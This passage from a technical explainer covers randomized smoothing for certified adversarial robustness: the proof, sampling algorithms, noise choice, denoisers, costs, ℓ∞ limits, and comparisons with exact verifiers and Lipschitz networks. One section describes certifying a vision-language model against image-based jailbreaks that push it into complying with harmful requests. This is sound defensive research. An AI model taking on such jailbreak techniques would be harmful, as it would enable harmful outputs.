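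All the other labels together have probability 1 − pA, so pB cannot exceed that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives the form that most programs use:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The short formula gives a positive radius only if the winner has more than half the votes. It can also give a smaller radius than the full formula. If pA is 0.7 and pB is 0.1, the full formula gives 0.90σ and the short one 0.52σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because, in their experiments, the remaining votes usually went to a single runner-up.

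### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. Changing x by δ moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst possible base classifier.

The proof's only assumption about f is that it assigns label A to at least a share pA of the first cloud. The worst case is an f that meets this condition but assigns A to as little of the second cloud as possible. Such an f assigns A to the points that are least likely in the second cloud relative to the first, taking just enough of them to make up the share pA. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, guarantees that no other choice of points gives A a smaller share of the second cloud.

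For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp(a·δᵀz + b), where a is positive. It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side. For A to have exactly the share pA of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre towards it by the length of δ leaves A with the share

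Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the short formula. For example, with σ = 1 and pA = 0.867, A keeps at least 73% of the votes after a change of length 0.5, and at least 54% after a change of length 1. For the full formula, a second flat boundary limits the runner-up's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the length at which the two bounds are equal.

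Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius is tight. For every δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed label changes, so pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. A particular smoothed classifier may still be robust well beyond R. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves it unchanged and R is exactly the distance to its boundary. But for any positive radius, however small, they constructed a base classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere, although the theorem certifies only that radius.

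Before the 2019 theorem, Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence under the name PixelDP, and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. They derived their radius from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. PixelDP treats a small change to the picture like a change to one of those records. Another group then used information theory to obtain a larger radius. The 2019 theorem gives a larger radius than either, and a much larger one than Lecuyer's.

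### Estimating the vote from samples

In practice a program has to estimate pA by running the network on noisy copies. The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues has four steps, with a chosen error rate α:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on many fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
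3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the candidate's probability. This is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a chance of only α.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

With α = 0.001, a run has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a label and radius for which the guarantee is false. A wrong guess in the first step does not affect this guarantee. A label with less than half of the true votes almost never passes the last step, so the run usually abstains.

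The second step needs fresh samples because the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid only for a label chosen before the count. Picking the most frequent label from the same sample favours a label that is overrepresented by chance. Suppose two labels each have a probability of exactly one half, so that any positive radius would be wrong. If the program fixes the label in advance, that label gets a misleadingly high count with probability at most α. If it picks the label from the sample it counts, a misleadingly high count for either label produces a false certificate, and the error rate can reach 2α. Using a separate sample to pick the label takes only 100 extra runs of the network.

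Published certified accuracies for smoothing are approximate because a few of the certificates counted may be false. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this, which turns a measured 49% on 500 images with α = 0.001 into at least 48.2% with 99% confidence. The small number of images is a larger source of uncertainty, since 49% measured on 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

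A deployed system also has to take the vote each time it answers, though it can use far fewer samples if it doesn't need a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction routine took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples and answered 65% of test images correctly. It abstained on 12%, which fell to 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain much of the time with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, because such a change can bring the vote close to even while the certificate remains true.

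### A radius for the small network

The two-input network from the earlier sections has the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

With σ = 1 and the input at (0, 0), x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, and a vote goes to the other class whenever the margin is negative.

Both hidden neurons are on when x1 is larger than |x2|, which has probability 1/4. The margin is then 2.5 − 2x1, which is negative if x1 is above 1.25. The part of this region where x1 is at most 1.25 is a quarter of a square with half-width 1.25, so it has probability (2Φ(1.25) − 1)²/4. Subtracting this from 1/4 gives the probability that both neurons are on and the margin is negative, which is Φ(1.25)(1 − Φ(1.25)), or about 0.094.

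If exactly one neuron is on, the margin is negative when that neuron's input exceeds 2.5. The inputs to the two neurons are independent and have standard deviation √2. The probability that a given neuron is the only one on and has an input above 2.5 is therefore half of 1 − Φ(2.5/√2), and the two cases together contribute about 0.039.

The other class therefore gets 0.133 of the votes and the right class gets 0.867, so the ideal radius is Φ⁻¹(0.867), about 1.11. By direct calculation, the nearest input at which the smoothed classifier changes its label is about 1.16 away, so the certificate is slightly conservative. The base network's exact radius is 1.25, which differs from 1.16 because smoothing moved the boundary.

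A real run does not know pA. If the count comes out exactly as expected and α is 0.001, the certified radius depends on the number of samples as follows:

| Samples | Radius for the small network | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 3.81σ |

The last column applies when every vote agrees. Even if f returned the same label everywhere, making the true radius infinite, n unanimous votes would establish only that pA is at least α^(1/n). The largest radius they can certify grows very slowly with n. A radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 unanimous votes, and ten million would certify only 4.83σ.

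Because of this ceiling, the certified accuracy reported for smoothing drops to exactly zero beyond some radius. The ceiling also provides a quick check on published numbers. The summary table in the 2019 paper lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling for that σ is 1.9, so the entry must be an error. The detailed table in the appendix lists the 19% under σ = 1.

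### How much noise to add

The formula multiplies σ by Φ⁻¹(pA), and more noise usually lowers pA. The small network shows what happens at each end:

| σ | Votes for the right class | Ideal radius | Radius with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9999% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 61.6% | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Too little noise makes the vote nearly unanimous, so the ceiling determines the radius, while too much often puts the noisy copies on the wrong side of the boundary. The best of the four values is 0.5, but identifying it required trying them on this input.

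The same trade-off appears across a whole test set. On CIFAR-10 in 2019, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 77% and a certified accuracy of 42% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1. With σ = 1, standard accuracy fell to 47% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 34%, but certified accuracy was 22% at radius 1 and 14% at radius 1.5.

Choosing σ separately for each input can break the proof, because the theorem compares two noise clouds of the same size, and different values of σ at x and at a neighbouring input define different smoothed classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. To establish this, one smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, chooses σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice does not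 change. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to certify a radius within which the label does not change. The final radius is the smaller of these two radii. The error rates of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of α.

On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples, this method certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that adapted σ. The advertised 15.6% improvement is relative, equal to about six percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.25, without fine-tuning, certified 57.0% at that radius, but the adaptive system offers a single model that gives useful certificates at every radius. It certified 6.7% of images at radius 2, where σ = 0.25 certifies none. On one graphics processor, it took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

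### A base classifier that can cope with noise

This noise is much larger than the adversarial changes covered by the certificate. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, where d is the number of values in the picture. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and σ = 0.5, that is about 194, while the certified radius cannot exceed 1.9 with 100,000 samples. A classifier trained without noise tends to fail on such noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Smoothing an ordinarily trained network gave 8.4% accuracy on unaltered images, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, while smoothing a network trained with noise gave 63.4%.

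Lecuyer's group introduced the simplest remedy, which is to add the same Gaussian noise to the training images. Later methods target the smoothed classifier more directly. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples crafted against it, and MACER trains the network to increase the certified radius.

Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of a classifier trained on clean pictures. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture, and image generators use them to turn noise into pictures.

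*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use a diffusion model to remove the noise that smoothing adds. At step t, a diffusion model takes a picture of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·e, where x is the original picture, e is standard Gaussian noise, and a falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σe, so the program finds the step at which √((1 − a)/a) equals σ and multiplies the noisy picture by √a. For example, if σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The model then predicts the noise, and the program subtracts it all at once, because removing it over many small steps would take longer and let errors build up.

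The denoised picture can differ from the original in ways that cause classification errors, and the difference grows with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore draw random noise, adjust it to increase the classifier's error, denoise the noisy picture and train the classifier on the result.

Smoothing has improved a good deal on ImageNet since 2019. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report a newer design that combines noise with Lipschitz-limited layers, but on ImageNet it certifies fewer images than the diffusion method with hard-case training at all three radii below. The table gives the share of test images certified at each ℓ2 radius, with the best σ for that radius:

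| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 43% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser with no further training, run by Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser and hard-case training, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 62.8% | 46.6% |
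| Noise and Lipschitz-limited layers, Dhar and colleagues, 2026 | 55.6% | 41.1% | 24.8% | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The 2025 ImageNet results with hard-case training come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of between four and five percentage points. At radius 0.5 the method beat the earlier way of fine-tuning on denoised pictures by 74 images to 68, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that it is better. On CIFAR-10 the main gains are at larger radii, since SmoothAdv had already reached 63.4% at radius 0.5. The comparison by Dhar and colleagues also needs care, because its row for plain smoothing shows 0% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

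### Cutting the cost of sampling

Using 100,000 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At 110 seconds each, the 500 ImageNet images in their test needed about 15 hours for each noise level. The samples are independent, so extra processors reduce the waiting time but not the total computation.

Using fewer samples shrinks the certified radius, often by a tolerable amount. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule of thumb for classifiers whose top class usually wins the vote by a clear margin. With n samples, the average certified radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the ideal one, where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. This predicts 83% of the ideal radius with 1,000 samples and 98% with 100,000. For the small network, the actual figures are 86% and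 99%.

A program can also stop as soon as the count is decisive. This requires a confidence limit that stays valid however often the program checks it, because repeatedly checking an ordinary limit and stopping when the result is favorable would raise the error rate. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Voracek's 2024 method of this kind cut the time on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 seconds. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.9%.

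Laplace-bridged smoothing, Lin and colleagues' own method, goes much further and almost eliminates the noisy runs. It runs the network once on the clean picture and approximates its response to noise with a straight-line formula. Combining this with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores. The method converts that into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes very little computation, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and uses the counts in the usual Clopper–Pearson limit and radius formula.

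This method took 0.7 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, compared with 9.8 and 123.5 for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. Its reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 was 75.2%, without any training on noise.

That last figure is the reason to distrust the certificates. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires at least 97.7% of the noisy votes to go to the winning label. When Lin and colleagues sampled the real votes of a network trained without noise, they could certify only 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, which requires 84% of the votes, and none at radius 1. The new method therefore appears to be wrong about the noisy vote for most of the images.

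The Clopper–Pearson limit in this method covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the approximate score distribution when the scores vary little, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and is not used to compute the radius. The straight-line formula is also doubtful here, because noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. The theorem applies only to a fixed function under noise, so it doesn't cover the approximation itself, which changes with every input. The method may be a useful quick estimate of robustness, but its radii lack the guarantee that "certified" implies.

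### Smoothing a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and writes an answer. Smoothing relies on a vote, but counting exact answers would be useless because two answers with the same meaning rarely have the same wording. Seferis and colleagues add a second model, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into classes. The classes can be harmful and harmless, the commands a robot accepts, or groups of answers that mean the same thing.

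Their experiment concerns jailbreaks, in which an attacker alters a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They kept each harmful prompt fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the picture, and collected answers from LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model. Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model, judged whether each answer was harmful. If "harmless" wins the vote, it is guaranteed to still win after any change to the picture smaller than the radius.

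The vote yielded a positive radius for most of the individually plotted prompts. One failed because the model's answers to the noisy pictures were mostly harmful. With 100 samples, the average radius was about half of what 10,000 samples gave, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, while a single ordinary answer took about 1.6 seconds. Using 100 samples may therefore be fast enough for a system that needs a certificate with each answer.

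The paper corrects for the oracle's mistakes. If the oracle misjudges a fraction e of the answers, and q is the lower bound on the share it judges harmless, then the share that is actually harmless is at least (q − e)/(1 − 2e). When q is above one half, this bound is at least q, so the paper concludes that users can ignore the errors as long as e is below one half.

This depends on the oracle being equally likely to err in both directions, which seems optimistic for a content filter. Suppose 48% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle passes all of them plus 10% of the harmful ones. It will pass about 53% of all answers, and with enough samples the program will issue a certificate even though most of the answers are harmful. An operator would need to measure the two error rates separately. The published algorithm also uses the same samples to pick the winning class and to bound its share,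 so the limit has to be strict enough to allow for that.

The guarantee covers only changes to the picture within the certified ℓ2 radius, which is at most 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt. The certified output is just the word "harmless", and the smoothed system does not produce an answer for the user in this setting.

### Why ℓ∞ regions are hard in high dimensions

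If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255 on a 32 by 32 colour picture, but less than one colour level (1/255) on a 224 by 224 picture. Certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on the larger picture would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 and, with 100,000 samples, a σ of at least 3.2.

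Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other distances as well as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. Three groups studied this question in 2020, with discouraging results for ℓ∞. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier. They proved that its variance must be at least of the order of dε² in 99% of the pixels. The typical noise in one pixel therefore grows at least in proportion to ε√d, and when d is large enough it hides the content of the image.

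In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar and colleagues showed that for several families of noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. Yang and colleagues proved a more general result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), showing that no smoothing method that uses only the probability of the winning label can certify a useful ℓ∞ radius beyond the order of 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so a better noise distribution can increase the radius only by a constant factor.

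These theorems do not determine how much noise a real picture can tolerate. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a classifier can average them. Averaging each 4 by 4 block turns a 224 by 224 picture into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise by four. Cohen and colleagues argued that because larger pictures tolerate more noise, σ, and with it the ℓ2 radius, can grow with resolution. But the ℓ2 length of a uniform change in brightness is also four times as large at 224 by 224 as at 56 by 56. Higher resolution therefore need not make the ℓ∞ problem harder, but this argument doesn't show that it makes the problem easier.

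On small images, the problem appears quickly as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the ℓ∞ region of radius 2/255, so the 62.8% certified accuracy that Hedayatnia and colleagues reached at 0.5 carries over to that region. An ℓ2 ball must have a radius of 1.74 to contain the ℓ∞ region of radius 8/255. Sun and colleagues reached 8.8% certified accuracy at 1.75, compared with the 35.5% that α,β-CROWN certified at 8/255 on a network trained for the purpose.

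The impossibility proofs assume that the certificate uses only the probability of the winning label, so they don't rule out every form of smoothing. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, or designing smoothing specifically for problems with many classes. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the results seem to make smoothing "a doomed method" for high-dimensional problems, and analyses the certification step to look for a way round them. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) raises a related worry about ℓ2 itself, since the noise has a length of about σ√d while the certified radius is at most about 4σ. It acknowledges that this argument is far from rigorous, and later ImageNet results show that the mismatch does not prevent useful ℓ2 certificates on large images.

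## Choosing between an exact proof and a statistical certificate

The three ways to obtain a local guarantee are to analyse a finished network with a verifier, to build a Lipschitz network (one with a known limit on how fast its scores can change), and to smooth a classifier with noise and count the votes. The first two give deterministic certificates, which involve no sampling, while smoothing gives a statistical one.

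| | Exact verifier | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function covered | The network itself | The network itself | The majority vote of the network's answers under noise |
| Region and distance | Usually an ℓ∞ box, or ranges of physical quantities | Usually an ℓ2 ball | Usually an ℓ2 ball |
| Possible error | A bug, or rounding that the proof ignores | The same, or a wrong Lipschitz constant | A bug or rounding, plus an unlucky sample |
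| Access needed | The weights, and a design the verifier supports | Control of the design and training | The model's answers |
| Cost of a certificate | From under a second to hours, sometimes without a result | One run of the network | Usually 100,000 runs |
| Cost of an answer alone | One run | One run | About 100 runs or more |

A certificate is useful only if it applies to the function you need to verify. Suppose a network answers "panda" everywhere near an image, except in a tiny patch at distance 0.01 where it answers "wombat". A complete verifier will eventually find the patch and return a counterexample. Noisy copies of the image almost never land in the patch, so smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of up to 1.9. Both results are correct because the counterexample applies to the original network and the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

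Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, draw the same distinction for text, where distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Their Lipschitz method certifies the original classifier in a single run. The smoothing method they compared it with certifies only the smoothed classifier, which was also much less accurate on unaltered text.

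Smoothing is the only one of the three methods that works without the model's weights. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that it can be applied to a model available only through a provider's interface. A user who cannot retrain such a model to handle noise can put a denoiser in front of it. But the queries may be expensive. At a tenth of a cent per query, a certificate that takes 100,000 queries costs $100. The provider must also keep the model unchanged during sampling, because the theorem applies to one fixed function.

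When a verifier cannot certify an input, it may return a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect and use in training, whereas a user whose smoothing program abstains learns only that the vote was too close to certify.

Smoothing runs the network the same number of times for every image, so its running time is predictable. A verifier may finish at once or reach its time limit and return "unknown", as α,β-CROWN did on about 5% of the 60,000 checks in the 2026 certified-training benchmark. But a smoothing certificate covers only a ball around one input, so the network must be run on many noisy copies of each new input. A verifier can sometimes do all its work in advance. For example, a proof about an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network covers a whole class of encounters, so nothing needs certifying in flight.

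### Why smoothing is a Lipschitz method

The smoothing theorem behind a statistical certificate is exact. If pA, the winning label's true share of the votes, is known, the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) follows with certainty. The radius of 1.11 at σ = 1 for the two-neuron network in the earlier sections needed no sampling. For a larger network, pA is estimated from samples, and that estimate is the only statistical part of the certificate.

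The theorem is also closely related to the one behind Lipschitz networks. When the input moves by δ, the winning label keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(pA at x + δ) ≥ Φ⁻¹(pA at x) − ‖δ‖/σ.

The same inequality holds with the two inputs swapped, so Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, which means it has Lipschitz constant 1/σ in ℓ2 distance. Hadi Salman and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Sun and colleagues used it to prove that σ may vary between regions.

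Brau and colleagues use this limit to recover the smoothing radius. They treat Φ⁻¹ of each label's vote share as that label's score. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and one score can fall while another rises, so the difference between two scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by that constant, as for any Lipschitz network, gives

(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2/σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

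which is the radius in the 2019 theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

Converting the vote share with Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius. The raw vote share is also Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.4/σ, so a program could skip the conversion and divide the share's lead over one half by that constant. For the two-neuron network, this would give a radius of 0.92 instead of 1.11, and no input could get a radius above 1.25σ.

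Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both certify robustness by limiting how fast the classifier's score can change with the input. In a Lipschitz network, this limit comes from the weights, so the designer has to control every layer, but one forward pass then gives the exact score. Smoothing gets the limit from added noise and works with any base classifier, but the smoothed score has to be estimated by sampling.

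Smoothing therefore works even on networks with no useful limit on how fast their outputs change. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 image classifier around one CIFAR-10 picture, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, but a vote over a network's answers to noisy copies of an input has a limit even when the network contains such layers.

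### Converting one distance into another

Comparing an ℓ∞ box with an ℓ2 ball requires converting the radius. For an input with d numbers, a ball needs a radius of ε√d to cover a box of radius ε, because the box's corners are that far from its center.

| Input | Numbers | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
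| ImageNet photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

A smoothing program can easily certify a radius of 0.43. To certify a radius of 3.04 with σ = 1, it must show that at least 99.88% of the votes on heavily noised images go to one label. The ImageNet results in the previous section stop at a radius of 2.0, which covers an ℓ∞ change of about 1.3 colour levels.

Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee loses even more. The largest ℓ2 ball inside a box of radius ε has radius ε in any number of dimensions. A proof for ℓ∞ radius 8/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, although the box's corners are 1.74 from its center.

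Often neither region contains the other, so a certificate for one does not establish robustness in the other. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 allows a single colour value to change by 63 levels, which an ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 forbids. The box allows all 3,072 values to change by two levels at once, which falls outside the ball.

Published accuracies at different distances therefore cannot be ranked directly. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 certified-training benchmark certifies 66.04% of images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, while the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies 62.8% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. But an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 is enough to cover the ℓ∞ box, and at that smaller radius the smoothed classifier would certify at least 62.8% of images and possibly more than the benchmark network does.

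A certificate can be compared safely by converting it only to a region inside the certified one and treating the result as a lower limit. The largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for their LipNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or about 0.42, which covers an ℓ∞ change of 1.95 levels. Pixel values in stored images change in whole levels, so the certificate covers a change of one level everywhere but falls just short of covering two.

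Results that use the same distance can be compared directly. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 (36/255) on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.08% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image, while the largest LipNeXt network reached 41.2%. The models and training differ, but smoothing leads by a similar amount at radius 1, so it currently certifies a larger share of large photographs under ℓ2 distance.

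### How many certificates may be false

At the usual α = 0.001, 10,000 smoothing runs produce at most 10 false certificates on average. That error rate may be acceptable to someone who relies on a single certificate, but probably not to someone who needs all 10,000 to be true.

The remedy is a smaller α. The chance that at least one certificate is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the runs are independent. To keep it below 5% over 10,000 runs, each run needs α = 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. The effect on the radius is surprisingly small:

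| α for each run | Highest possible radius, 100,000 samples | Radius for the two-neuron network, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.81σ | 1.10 |
| 0.000005 | 3.67σ | 1.09 |
| 0.000000001 | 3.53σ | 1.08 |

If each certificate has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, the chance that any of the 10,000 is false is at most one in 100,000, and the largest radius that can be certified is about 7% smaller.

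Hu and colleagues say that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing "unsuitable for security-critical applications", where guarantees must be absolute. They accept that a user can lower the error rate, α, but say this requires significantly more noisy copies. However, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many copies to keep the same highest radius, and just under four times as many to keep the same radius for the two-neuron network.

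Sampling errors also tend to be small. Suppose the vote is exactly even, so that any positive radius would be false. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, even a count so lucky that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring would certify a radius of only about 0.01σ. A software bug can cause a much larger error, and deterministic certifiers have had serious bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations were unsound in ways that could be exploited. No certificate is absolute in practice, and a one-in-a-billion chance of sampling error is unlikely to be the weakest part of a system.

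An attacker creates two problems that the usual α = 0.001 does not account for. First, if an attacker can submit the same input a thousand times, the chance that at least one run gives a false guarantee may be as high as 63%. The operator therefore has to choose α based on the number of runs an attacker could trigger, not the number of inputs. Second, an attacker may be able to predict the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the system draws fresh noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing how to change the input. If a system reuses a known list of 100 noise patterns, its vote is a fixed function that an attacker can search for weaknesses.

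Hu and colleagues have a stronger argument about computation. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one processor about 64 days. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing use at most 1,000 test images for this reason, which makes small differences between methods hard to establish. One run of a two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network takes a lot of computation, but far less than the 100,000 runs of an ordinary image classifier used to certify one image by smoothing.

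Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is often enough for randomized smoothing. But using fewer samples shrinks the certified radius, and even a hundred runs of the model may be too slow for a system that has to respond in milliseconds. For such a system, sampling time is a better reason to reject smoothing than its error rate.

### When the probability covers inputs instead of noise

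In randomized smoothing, only the noise is random, so the guarantee holds for every input in the ball as long as the vote has been estimated correctly. Several newer methods also offer "probabilistic" guarantees, but their probability is over the inputs themselves, which makes the claim much weaker.

Conformal prediction uses a sample of measurements to set a limit that a new measurement probably won't exceed. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply it to perturbation regions. In the simplest version, the user chooses a probability distribution over the region, and a program draws m inputs from it, records how far the margin falls on each, and takes the largest fall as the limit. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the fall on a new input from the same distribution has a probability of at most ε of exceeding the limit. For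 example, 6,905 draws give 99.9% confidence that the fall exceeds the limit on at most one input in a thousand. If the original margin is larger than the limit, then with the same confidence at least 99.9% of the inputs in the region, weighted by the chosen distribution, keep their label.

The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 0.1%, where an attacker would look. The weighted-sum classifier in the opening section passed a million random tests but failed badly on the worst change. A conformal analysis with random changes would classify the region as almost certainly safe.

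The method is more useful where exact analysis fails and the changes really are random. Hashemi and colleagues study segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verifier NNV, gives the example of a street-scene network with 256 × 512 × 19 scores, or nearly 2.5 million. Separate limits on so many scores would be very loose, so Hashemi and colleagues first enclose a sample of outputs in a convex shape. They then approximate the network by one whose outputs stay inside the shape, measure the approximation error on new samples, and widen the shape to allow for that error.

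One objection to using smoothing for segmentation is that the error probabilities of all the pixels add up. At α = 0.001 for each of 131,072 pixels, the sum is 131, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Lowering α solves this if samples are plentiful. With 100,000 samples, keeping the total at 0.001 reduces the highest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ. With 100 samples, it falls from 1.50σ to 0.95σ, so the objection matters when the network is too slow to run many times.

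*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the conformal mode as a complement to sound analysis for problems that deterministic methods cannot handle. NNV's Python successor, n2v, also has a conformal mode. In Kaulen and colleagues' account of the 2025 verifier competition, NNV's developers state that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

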